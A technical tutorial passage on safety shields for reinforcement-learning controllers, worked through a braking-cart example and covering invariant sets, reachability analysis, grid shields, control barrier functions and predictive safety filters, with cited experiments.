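Half a second after the brakes come on, the measured state is already outside the set and no action passes the check. The crash can no longer be avoided, although a shield can use such mismatches between predicted and measured states to detect a wrong model, as the section on testing explains. Braking at 1.6 m/s² from p = 6 and v = 3 would have avoided the crash by stopping the cart at 8.81 metres.

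The remedy is to build the set with the weakest braking the cart might have:

p + v²/3.2 ≤ 10

The largest safe action at p = 6 and v = 3 then falls from 0.28 to −0.30, so the cart must already be slowing down. If the brakes are stronger than 1.6 m/s², the cart only stops sooner. A more cautious designer might assume 1 m/s², but then the cart comes to rest at 10.5 metres and the starting state is outside the set.

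The figure of −0.30 also depends on the assumption that the brakes still deliver gentle commands exactly and only their maximum has dropped. If they instead deliver 80 per cent of every command, the shield has to command −0.38 to get the same effect. The safety model has to specify which case applies.

With uncertain brakes, the definition of invariance becomes stricter. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls a set robust control invariant if every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside the set for every disturbance within the bounds. The same action must work for all of these disturbances, because the shield has to select it before the brakes' actual performance is known.

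### What the safety model must cover

A safety model can be much simpler than a simulator. The cart's model can leave out the reward, the camera image and the battery level, provided that a low battery does not weaken the brakes. Krasowski and colleagues require only that the model cover everything relevant to safety and over-approximate it, so the model must include every motion the real system could make and may include others. If no motion in the model reaches the failure set, then no real motion does, but this guarantee can fail if the model omits even one real motion. Extra motions make the shield more conservative.

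Standard methods of fitting a model to data do not produce such a model. They minimise the average error, which does not limit how far the real system can deviate, as *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains. The cart's average deceleration over many stops might be 1.8 m/s², but a shield that relied on this figure would be wrong whenever the brakes did worse. The paper keeps the fitted model and adds a set of possible deviations just large enough to account for every recorded run.

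Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, modeled a real car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h with the same disc and pad. They varied the temperature, sprayed water during two stops and let the disc corrode before another. A single conventional model fitted to six of the stops had a mean-square pressure error more than seven times that of any model fitted to one stop. After they added bounds on the model's deviations from the measurements, its predictions enclosed all six stops and the two they had held back.

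Two successful predictions are weak evidence that the bounds will hold in future. For n tests and k fitted bounds, the expected probability that the model covers a new test is at least

1 − k/(n + 1)

With six tests and six bounds this is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. A figure of 99 per cent would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests. The formula also applies only if the new stop is of the same kind as the recorded ones, which all used the same brake pressure. A designer who takes disturbance bounds from data therefore has a hard guarantee only if the bounds are right, and the evidence for that is statistical.

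Small data sets tend to produce bounds that are too narrow. The 2026 paper *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* identified disturbances on a small car-like robot and reported that an estimate from a single run was over-optimistic. With three runs pooled, the predicted sets contained 98.2 per cent of the measurements from a new run, slightly below the 99 per cent target. Bounds can also become outdated. When Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, the pressure left the predicted range for part of the stop, and they had to nearly triple the bound on the torque error.

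### The sampling interval

The shield can change the action only once per interval, so it must make sure that a bad action does no irreparable harm before the next check. The cart's invariant safe set is the same for every interval, since full braking takes the cart to the same resting point. The safe actions are not the same. These are the limits at p = 6 and v = 3, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s²:

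| Interval between checks | Largest safe acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m/s² (the motor's limit) |
| 0.5 s | 0.28 m/s² |
| 1 s | −0.68 m/s² |

Faster checks therefore make a shield more permissive without making it less safe, provided that the computer can finish each check in time.

The model should also include any delay between a command and its effect. The hydraulic unit on the test bench had a dead time of 0.14 seconds. If the cart had the same delay and coasted at 3.14 m/s, it would travel another 0.44 metres before the brakes took hold. A shield that had just permitted 0.28 would have left no room for this extra distance.

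The system must also be safe between checks. The cart never moves backwards, so within each step it is closest to the wall at the end, and checking only the end is enough for the cart but not in general. A vehicle moving at 4 m/s and checked every half second covers two metres between checks, so it could hit a one-metre obstacle without any sampled position falling inside the obstacle. To prevent this, Hobbs and colleagues mention calculating the path at finer intervals or shrinking the permitted region by enough to cover whatever could happen between checks.

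### Realizability

A shield cannot enforce its requirements in a state where no action meets them. A requirement is realizable if the system can satisfy it whatever the environment does. This is stronger than being satisfiable, which only means that some course of events satisfies it. The one-step rule for the cart, p′ ≤ 10, is satisfiable but not realizable over all states, because at p = 9.5 and v = 3 even full braking leads to p′ = 10.75. The induction proof shows that every state in the invariant safe set has an action that satisfies p′ + v′²/4 ≤ 10.

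Conflicts between rules are harder to spot. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example with two whole numbers, where in each turn the environment chooses x and then the system chooses y. One rule requires y to be greater than 1 in the turn after any x below 2. The other requires y to be less than x whenever x is at least 2. The system can satisfy either rule alone. But if the environment chooses 1 and then 2, the system needs a whole number between 1 and 2, and there is none. If y could be any real number, the rules would not conflict, because 1.5 would always satisfy both. Their method searches for short sequences of this kind, which show the designer why a set of rules cannot work.

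*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to continuous control. It calls a shield that has an answer in every state a proper shield. The designer writes the requirements in an extension of linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "in the next step". The extension adds comparisons between real-valued expressions, which can include products, so it can express the cart's v²/4.

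Before anyone uses the shield, a program checks that the requirements are realizable. It replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and works out which combinations of values the system can produce after each move of the environment. In the example with whole numbers, when x is 2, the system can make "y is greater than 1" true or "y is less than x" true, but not both. The result is a game with finitely many cases, which standard methods for temporal logic can solve.

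No such program is certain to finish for the full logic, because it includes an operator that refers to a variable's previous value, and repeated use of this operator gives a requirement unlimited memory. Kim and colleagues sketch a proof that the designer can rewrite a requirement without the operator if the current values fully determine the next values of the variables that matter. For a point that moves by a in each step, "x equals its previous value plus the previous a" becomes "if x + a lies in a region now, x will lie in that region next". They call the requirements that can be rewritten this way the anticipation fragment, and the check always finishes for them. The cart's equations meet the condition, but a cart whose brakes deliver an unknown deceleration between 1.6 and 2 m/s² does not fit as it stands.

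The fragment also covers rules that depend on the past. A robot may avoid every obstacle but oscillate in front of one forever, so Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. To compare continuous values, they divided positions and actions into cells. Such a rule can easily forbid too much. With coarse action cells and a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test runs. With the finest cells and the same memory, it never ran out in 500 runs, but the check still showed that the requirements were unrealizable, a fault that testing alone would have missed.

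### The navigation experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that crosses an unfamiliar room to reach a target. The robot measures distances to obstacles with 23 laser beams and chooses how far to turn and how far to move. One rule forbids turning towards a side where an obstacle is too close, and another limits each movement to the free distance ahead.

They trained the policies with PPO and no shield. By the end of training, the robot reached its target in 98.1 per cent of runs and collided in 1.2 per cent. In separate tests of 500 runs per policy, the fully trained policies did worse. The "partly trained" policies below come from an earlier stage of training, and the "blind" policy is expert A without its laser readings. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that succeeded and the percentage that ended in a collision.

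| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Same rules, closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Partly trained A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Partly trained B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Blind | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The collision rules removed the collisions but hardly changed the success rate of the trained policies, because robots that would have crashed now oscillated until time ran out. The rule against loops freed some of these robots. The experts gained only a few percentage points, about as much as results varied between batches of test runs, but the blind policy improved far more.

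The blind policy's remaining collisions occurred because the laser beams do not cover the whole room. The shield's calculation was correct for the obstacles it had measured, so the fault, as with the weak brakes, was in its assumptions about the world. Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent these collisions.

In a second test, four simulated agents had to swap sides without coming too close to each other. The shield raised the success rate from 53–66 per cent to 93–97 per cent and eliminated collisions. These agents had never learned to avoid each other, so the comparison overstates the shield's benefit. A fairer comparison is with constrained reinforcement learning in the navigation task, where a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for collisions still collided in 5 to 9 per cent of runs.

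The navigation robot is an easier case than the cart in one respect. It moves exactly as far as the action specifies and has no momentum, so standing still always avoids a collision with a fixed obstacle. Looking one step ahead is therefore enough, and the difficulty with realizability comes from the loop rule. For a machine with momentum, the designer would first have to find a condition like p + v²/4 ≤ 10 and write it into the requirements, because the check can only show that the simpler rule fails.

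Kim and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The check requires an answer even in states that a shielded robot could never reach, so it may reject requirements that would work in practice. They also give no bound on how long the shield takes to find a safe action at run time. A cart moving at 3 m/s travels 30 centimetres in each tenth of a second that it waits for one.

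## Computing the safe set in advance

A shield can respond quickly at run time if the designer has already computed the invariant safe set. Without a formula like the cart's, a computer has to find the set numerically, which can take from seconds to days. All the methods below start from the failure set and the safety model, and most become impractical as the number of state variables grows.

### Grid shields

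The most direct method divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. The designer supplies the equations of motion or a simulator, the failure set, a cell size and a short list of actions.

1. It discards every cell that contains a failure state.
2. For each remaining cell and each action, it finds all the cells that the system could be in one time step later, starting from anywhere in the cell.
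3. It discards every cell in which each action could lead to a discarded cell.
4. It repeats step 3 until a pass discards nothing.

The procedure must end because the number of cells is finite and removed cells never return. The surviving cells form an invariant safe set. The procedure outputs a table that lists, for each surviving cell, the actions that lead only to surviving cells. At run time, the shield looks up the current cell in this table. The guarantee is hard if step 2 finds every reachable cell.

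With cells of 10 centimetres by 0.1 m/s, the cart has 100 × 60 = 6,000 cells, and the procedure discards all of them. A cart just short of the wall at 10 metres and moving at 0.09 m/s needs 2 millimetres to stop, so it may hit the wall, and the procedure discards the last cell in the slowest row. From the cell before it, a cart can cross into the discarded cell while stopping, so the procedure discards that cell too, and so on back along the track. A cart that never hits the wall must eventually slow down through this row, so the procedure also discards every other cell. The grid allows a cart under full braking to creep forward forever, which the real cart cannot do. Adding a row of 100 cells for a stationary cart fixes the problem.

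The repaired shield is safe but conservative. Suppose the listed actions are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s². At p = 6 and v = 3, the shield permits −2 and −1 but blocks coasting, even though coasting is safe from exactly this state. It permits an action only if the action is safe from every state in the cell. Near the cell's far corner, at 6.1 metres and 3.1 m/s, coasting takes the cart to 7.65 metres, where it needs 2.40 metres to stop and has only 2.35. The table also doesn't cover actions between the listed ones, so a designer who uses PPO must either restrict the policy to the list or round its outputs to a permitted action.

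Smaller cells make the shield more permissive, but halving their width multiplies their number by 4 for the cart and by 64 for a drone with six state variables. Dividing each of the drone's six variables into 100 intervals gives 10¹² cells, so a table with one byte per cell would take up a terabyte.

### Finding the reachable cells by simulation

Step 2 is hard even when there are few cells. If a machine moves nonlinearly and also changes abruptly, as when a ball bounces or a valve switches, no algorithm can decide in every case which cells it can reach. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues use simulation instead in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023). They place n evenly spaced points per dimension in each cell, simulate every action from each point for one time step, and record where the runs end. This takes n² runs per cell and action in two dimensions, rising to n⁶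 in six.

Their main example is a bouncing ball that a player has to keep from coming to rest. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit works only when the ball is above four metres, and each bounce removes a random part of the ball's speed. To test a finished shield, they ran it for a million episodes with a player that acted at random. They used random actions because a trained policy may have learned to avoid danger and would hardly test the shield. For comparison, they used JuliaReach, a program that computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the ball could reach.

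| Cell width | How reachable cells were found | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 16 points per dimension | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state judged unsafe |
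| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

There are 900,000 of the wider cells and 3.6 million of the narrower ones. Sampling is over a hundred times faster than the symbolic computation, even though the ball's motion between bounces is linear, which favours JuliaReach. But sampling gives no hard guarantee, because it can miss a reachable cell. It missed an important one when it used two points per dimension in the wider cells.

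A million episodes without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about five in a million when the player acts at random. A learner that earns more reward near the edge of the safe set might encounter a missed transition more often. In another example, a voltage converter, a shield computed on the coarsest grid from two sample points per dimension passed the same test. With three or four points, the same grid yielded no shield, so the two-point shield existed only because sampling had missed some transitions. Those transitions were probably harmless, since grouping states into cells allows behaviour that the real system cannot produce, but the test alone could not have revealed them.

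A shield computed before training can also guide it. In a simulated cruise control task, a policy trained under the shield had 39 per cent lower costs than one that received the shield only after training and took a random permitted action whenever the shield intervened.

### Smaller tables and better coordinates

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) builds this method into Uppaal, a tool for modelling and checking systems that evolve over time. The user draws the model, states the safety requirement and specifies the grid, and the tool computes the safe set. It samples random outcomes from the simulator instead of covering them systematically, so it can miss rare ones. The user chooses how many times to repeat each run.

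The user must also decide whether to treat states outside the grid as safe. The ball has no obvious top speed, so some runs will leave the grid however large it is. The tool maps all states outside the grid to one extra cell. If the user declares this cell unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Declaring it safe makes the shield more permissive, but the shield is then sound only if nothing unsafe can happen outside the grid.

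The table for the ball has 1,430,000 cells, too many for a small on-board computer, but neighbouring cells usually permit the same actions. A compression algorithm starts from one cell and extends it into a rectangle, one dimension at a time. It stops when the next extension would take in cells with different permitted actions, overlap a finished rectangle or leave a remainder that no single rectangle can cover. The tool stores the resulting 2,972 regions as a decision tree, a series of comparisons such as whether the speed is below 3. The tree permits exactly the same actions as the table. Synthesis took 218 seconds and compression another 53. The tool must still process every cell before it can compress the table, so the limit on dimension remains.

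Changing coordinates helps at the earlier stage. When the grid used the ball's mechanical energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells were enough, synthesis took 5 seconds, and compression left 79 regions. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the ball remains in the same band of cells between bounces. For the cart, the resting point p + v²/4 similarly stays constant under full braking. On a grid of resting points and speeds, the cart therefore can't creep, and the extra row for standstill is unnecessary.

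### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A grid shield records only whether a cell is safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for each state, the smallest safety margin that the system will have from now on if it is controlled as well as possible. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) gives the version without disturbances, in which the value of a state x is

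V(x) = max over controls u of [min over times t of g(x(t))]

where g is the margin function, which is 10 − p for the cart. The safe states are those with V ≥ 0. The cart's best control is full braking, and the margin is smallest when the cart has stopped, so V = 10 − p − v²/4, the distance from the resting point to the wall. At p = 6 and v = 3 the value is 1.75.

Disturbances turn the calculation into a game. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe an opponent who picks the disturbance and can respond at once to the controller's choice. Wind does not respond to anyone, but one of the possible winds will be the worst for the chosen control, and the guarantee has to cover it. The value then follows from a differential equation:

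∂V/∂t + max over a, min over b of [∇V · f(x, a, b)] = 0

Here f gives the rate of change of the state under action a and disturbance b, and the bracket is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. For the cart, the bracket is −v(1 + a/2). While the cart is moving, this is zero under full braking and negative for any other action, so V never rises and only full braking keeps it constant.

A solver stores V at the points of a grid. It sets V = g everywhere and works backwards in time. At each point it estimates the slope of V from the neighbouring points, finds the best action against the worst disturbance, and updates V. It then keeps the lower of the old and new values, because a state from which failure is certain must not be marked safe again. As Derajić explains, the solver can continue until the values stop changing, which gives a result for unlimited time. The best actions also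 provide a backup controller, since they keep V as high as possible. A shield can pass every proposed action while V is well above zero and apply the best action when V approaches zero.

The method can handle nonlinear motion and safe sets of any shape, but the grid again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put it at four. *OptimizedDP* (2022), a faster solver, can handle six, but according to its documentation, computations of this kind can take hours or days.

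A safe set computed for six variables can still be too inaccurate to use. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared its planner with Hamilton-Jacobi tables for a simulated racing car. A model with three variables took over 38 hours to solve. A model with six took over 115 hours, even on a coarser grid, and filled 2.4 gigabytes. The car still crashed before completing three laps because interpolation between the widely spaced grid points was too inaccurate.

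Newer software has sharply cut computing times for small problems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds on one graphics card, using 51 grid points per variable. A problem with four variables took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 220 milliseconds with 51. A robot could therefore recompute the safe set for a small problem while it moves. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", meaning that computing time still grows with the number of variables as it did before.

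Their tests also show how much a result can depend on numerical details. On the problem with four variables, their solver at first found an unsafe set about 7 per cent smaller than the reference program did. The two results agreed to within 0.6 per cent once both programs treated the edge of the grid and the numerical smoothing in the same way. A smaller unsafe set means the shield treats more states as safe, so a designer should keep some distance from V = 0 and check that a finer grid gives the same boundary.

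Larger systems become tractable if they split into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues report exact safe sets for a drone model with ten variables whose equations separate into subsystems. Where the equations don't separate, the designer can treat some variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the shield more conservative. Bansal and colleagues also describe a real drone that learned by a policy gradient method without crashing, using a shield computed from a much simpler point-mass model. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, but their errors need separate treatment, which the section on learned shields covers.

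### Invariant sets stored as polytopes or zonotopes

Storing the boundary of the safe set instead of every point avoids the grid. A polytope is a region with flat faces, which a list of linear inequalities Cx ≤ q describes, one row for each face. The cart's safe set has a curved boundary, but a polytope with corners on the curve at speeds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s fits just inside it. Each half second of full braking takes the cart from one corner to the next, so this smaller set is invariant too. Its two steepest faces are

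p + 1.25v ≤ 11.5

p + 1.75v ≤ 13

From p = 6 and v = 3, an acceleration a makes the left side of the second inequality 12.75 + a, so a can be at most 0.25. The first inequality allows up to 0.33, so the polytope's limit is 0.25. The shield needs only a few multiplications to compute this limit, which is close to the exact limit of 0.28.

With disturbances, the next state is a region. A convenient shape for it is a zonotope, which consists of all points c + Gλ, where c is the centre, the columns of G are directions, and each entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. An action is safe if the whole zonotope lies inside the polytope. Krasowski and colleagues check this with a single test:

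Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

The first term gives the centre's position relative to each face. The second adds up the absolute values in each row, which gives how far the zonotope extends towards that face. If a gust can shift a moving cart by up to 5 centimetres in each half second, every row gains 0.05, and the largest safe acceleration falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The polytope would also have to shrink, because at its corners even full braking leaves no room for the gust.

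Finding a set that is invariant for a real machine is the difficult part. Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, search for the set together with a controller that keeps the system inside it. They start from a candidate zonotope and improve both by solving a convex program (an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is global). They then repeat this with each new candidate. Schäfer and Althoff, in *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis*, produce a sequence of sets whose volume never decreases. They approximate the motion by polynomials, which works better than straight-line approximations, especially in higher dimensions. Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, approximate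 the largest invariant set from inside, to within a guaranteed margin, and also compute the actions that keep the system in the set.

These methods scale better than a grid, though how far depends on the system. Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024), in *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, computed a set for a linear system with 100 state variables in under 15 seconds. That set covers 20 time steps, whereas an invariant set covers all time. Krasowski and colleagues used the method of Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff for a simulated drone with six variables. The search could have handled more variables, but their containment test requires a list of the set's faces, and deriving that list from a zonotope takes too much computation in higher dimensions.

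The zonotope's shape is also restrictive. Because it is convex and symmetric about its centre, it cannot describe all the free space around an obstacle, so the designer can use only a convex piece of that space.

The methods above assume that the system's equations are known. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, instead estimate the transition probabilities from recorded data, assuming these are linear in a set of known features. Their set guarantees safety with a stated probability over a limited number of steps, and the guarantee holds at a stated confidence level. They caution that the proof does not cover a shield that keeps updating itself from the same data, although engineers would most like to use it that way.

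### Control barrier functions

A designer who has a formula for the safe set can write it as h(x) ≥ 0 and control how fast the system may approach the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if every state in the region considered has an action a for which

ḣ(x, a) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate of change of h under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h does, and on the boundary h may not fall at all. For this reason the system cannot leave the set.

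Sign conventions differ between publications, so an engineer who copies a condition should check its signs. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives the same condition as Ames and colleagues. Older "barrier certificates" use B = −h, so safe states have B ≤ 0 and the condition forbids B to rise. Another early version uses a function that goes to infinity at the boundary and limits how fast it may grow. A correct condition lets h fall inside the safe set but not at its boundary. If the minus sign before α is missing, h has to rise everywhere inside the set, which no action of the cart can achieve.

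For the cart, h = 10 − p − v²/4, which is also the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, and ḣ = −v(1 + a/2). Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which would force the cart to brake fully whenever it moved, however far away the wall was. The modern condition removes this restriction.

Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the set. If the condition also holds outside the set, the system returns after noise or a modelling error pushes it out. The cart does not return, because nothing can raise its h. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse for bounded sets with a regular boundary. If any controller can keep the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the condition there, so in principle the condition excludes no such set. The difficulty is finding h, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort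 can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The theorem assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but the cart's shield acts only every half second. With α(h) = 2h, p = 6 and v = 3, h is 1.75 and the condition allows accelerations up to 0.33. If the cart holds 0.33 for half a second, it violates the condition before the shield's next check, and its resting point moves to 10.05 metres, which makes a crash certain.

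A sampled shield should instead compare h now with h at the next step. Suppose the next h must be at least half the present one, or 0.875:

0.25 − 0.875a − 0.0625a² ≥ 0.875

This caps the acceleration at −0.76, whereas plain invariance, which only requires the next h to be at least zero, allows up to 0.28. If h may not fall at all, the cap is −2, which is full braking. The choice of fraction therefore trades permissiveness for gentler behaviour. With one half, the cart brakes earlier, approaches the wall gradually, and has some distance in reserve if the model is slightly wrong. Most implementations then solve for the permitted action closest to the proposal, as the section on correcting unsafe proposals describes.

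Barrier functions can be built from sets as well as from formulas. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* builds one by scaling an invariant zonotope. Scaling keeps the zonotope's directions and changes only the bounds on λ, so the shield can use a few linear constraints to limit how close the next state comes to the boundary. The method can also use the set of states from which a predictive controller has a solution, without computing that set explicitly.

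### Choosing a method

| Method | What the designer supplies | Guarantee | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid shield | simulator or equations, short list of actions | hard if every reachable cell is found; statistical with sampling | a few million cells |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | equations, bounds on disturbances | hard, apart from numerical error | about four to six variables |
| Polytope or zonotope | equations, bounds, roughly convex operating region | hard | often well above six variables if the system is linear; costly face conversion |
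| Control barrier function | equations and a valid h | hard if the condition holds at every step | finding h |

When computing the safe set in advance, the number of variables in the safety model matters more than the number in the machine. The first step is therefore to simplify the model, as long as its disturbance bounds cover whatever it leaves out. This worked on real hardware for the drone with the point-mass model.

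If a braking distance or an energy can be derived from physics, as it can for the cart, a barrier function takes the least computation and is the easiest to check by hand. A grid shield suits a system that switches or bounces and has few actions. Sampling is adequate during development, but a symbolic computation is worth the 41 hours it takes where a failure could injure someone. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is better for up to four variables when obstacles have awkward shapes or disturbances matter. With more variables, zonotopes are usually the only one of these methods that finishes, provided the machine can do its work inside a convex region.

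A robot in an unfamiliar building may be unable to use any of these precomputed safe sets as they are. Derajić points out that a Hamilton-Jacobi solution holds only for the constraints used to compute it, so each newly observed obstacle requires a new computation. A grid or zonotope computed around a fixed failure set has the same limitation.

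## Checking an action by looking ahead at run time

A safe set computed in advance covers every state the machine could be in, but a shield only needs to check the current one. At run time, it can search for a safe way to continue after the proposed action and accept the action only if it finds one. The shield includes any newly observed obstacle in its next search, without recomputing a table of safe states.

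### Model predictive shielding

The simplest search tries a single continuation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced this method for machines whose dynamics are known and deterministic. The designer supplies a backup controller and a set of resting states where the machine can safely stay forever.

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
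2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a resting state without touching the failure set, the shield executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the backup controller's action.

The cart's backup controller is full braking, and its resting states are those in which it stands still at 10 metres or less. From p = 6 and v = 3, two proposals give these simulations:

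| Time (s) | +2, then full braking | 0, then full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.75 m at 4 m/s | 7.5 m at 3 m/s |
| 1.0 | 9.5 m at 3 m/s | 8.75 m at 2 m/s |
| 1.5 | 10.75 m at 2 m/s (past the wall) | 9.5 m at 1 m/s |
| 2.0 | 11.5 m at 1 m/s | 9.75 m, at rest |
| 2.5 | 11.75 m, at rest | |

The shield rejects full acceleration and brakes instead, but it accepts coasting.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can bring the machine safely to rest from it within N steps. A machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in recoverable states, by the same induction as for the invariant safe set. The shield accepts an action only after checking that it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and its action also leads to a recoverable state because it is the first step of a safe route to rest. The recoverable states therefore form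 an invariant safe set that nobody has to compute or store.

This set may be smaller than the largest one. If N allows only two braking steps, the shield rejects coasting, because the cart needs three to stop. If the backup controller brakes at only 1.5 m/s², the cart would stop at 10.5 metres after coasting, so the shield rejects coasting even though harder braking would stop the cart in time. A short horizon or weak braking by the backup controller can make the shield reject more safe actions, but doesn't make it less safe.

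The backup controller can itself be a neural network, since the shield tests it in simulation before relying on it. Only the behaviour around the resting states needs a proof. Bastani trained such a controller for a cart that balances a pole, a system with four state variables. The main policy, trained on runs of 200 steps, almost never kept the pole within its limits in runs of 1,000 steps, while the shielded version always did. A shield without the trained backup controller was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved. The guarantee for this example is not quite a proof, because Bastani used a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion to find the region in which the pole stays balanced.

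### Choosing when to switch

Model predictive shielding assumes that the backup controller takes over after one step, which can be needlessly strict. In an example from *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a simulated car has a clear lane ahead, and its backup manoeuvre is a lane change. While another vehicle occupies the neighbouring lane, the manoeuvre fails the check, so the shield intervenes even though driving straight on would be safe. The shield left the main controller's action unchanged on only 67.5 per cent of steps.

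A method called gatekeeper simulates running the main controller for various lengths of time before switching to the backup, and accepts the action if any of these simulated runs is safe. It never intervened in the same test. In another test, an obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot could shelter only in a side pocket. The robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal with model predictive shielding, but with gatekeeper it waited for one pass and then got through. Gatekeeper needs longer predictions to do this, which in the corridor covered up to 10 seconds under the main controller and 12 under the backup. It must also predict the main controller's actions, which is harder if the policy draws them at random.

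### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter uses an optimiser to find the continuation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have it solve this problem at every step, where a is the proposed action:

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖ over the planned actions u₀, …, u_{N−1}

subject to

- x₀ = the measured state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)
- xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ and uᵢ ∈ Uᵢ for i = 0, …, N − 1
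- x_N ∈ S_N

The function f is the safety model, and N is the horizon. Xᵢ and Uᵢ are the limits on states and actions, which tighten towards the end of the plan to leave room for model errors. S_N is the terminal set, a similarly tightened set of states from which a known controller can keep the machine safe. If the proposed action a is safe, the best u₀ equals a. The filter executes only u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step.

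For the cart, planning five steps ahead and requiring the cart to end at rest reduces the proposed acceleration from +2 to 0.28 m/s², the same limit that the invariant safe set gave. Model predictive shielding would instead brake fully.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. A learner had to swing it from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. Every 20-step plan had to end near the hanging position. The learner succeeded after eight attempts without violating the limits, whereas the same policy without the filter exceeded them. The filter refitted the model after each attempt and intervened less as the model became more accurate.

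### Why the previous plan remains valid

The filter needs recursive feasibility, which means that whenever it accepts an action, it can still find a safe plan at the next step.

Suppose the filter has found a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} through the states x₀, …, x_N and has executed u₀. If the model is exact, the machine is now at x₁, and the remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead through permitted states to x_N, which lies in the terminal set. If that set is invariant, some action keeps the machine inside it, and adding this action to the end gives a full plan of N steps. A valid plan therefore exists at the next step and, by induction, at every later one. In the cart example, the plan that allows the cart to coast is 0, −2, −2, −2. Half a second later, the cart can still follow −2, −2, −2 and then stand still.

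Wabersich and Zeilinger make a slightly weaker assumption. Their terminal controller must keep the machine within its limits but may let it leave the terminal set, so a full-length plan may not exist at the next step. In that case the filter solves the problem with N − 1 steps, then N − 2 and so on. The rest of the old plan always satisfies these shorter problems. When no steps are left, the machine is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

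### Disturbances and reachable tubes

With disturbances, the machine does not arrive exactly at x₁. Suppose that gusts can shift the moving cart by up to 5 centimetres in each half second. If it coasts once and then brakes fully, its position after each step lies in one of these intervals:

7.5 ± 0.05, 8.75 ± 0.10, 9.5 ± 0.15, 9.75 ± 0.20

A reachable tube is a sequence of sets that contains every state the machine could be in at each step. This tube ends at 9.95 metres at most, so coasting is still safe. Gusts of 7 centimetres would extend it to 10.03 metres, so the shield would have to reject coasting.

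The tube also restores recursive feasibility. If a gust has pushed the cart to 7.55 metres after the first step, three braking steps bring it to rest between 9.65 and 9.95 metres. This range lies inside the interval the old tube predicted, so the old plan still works.

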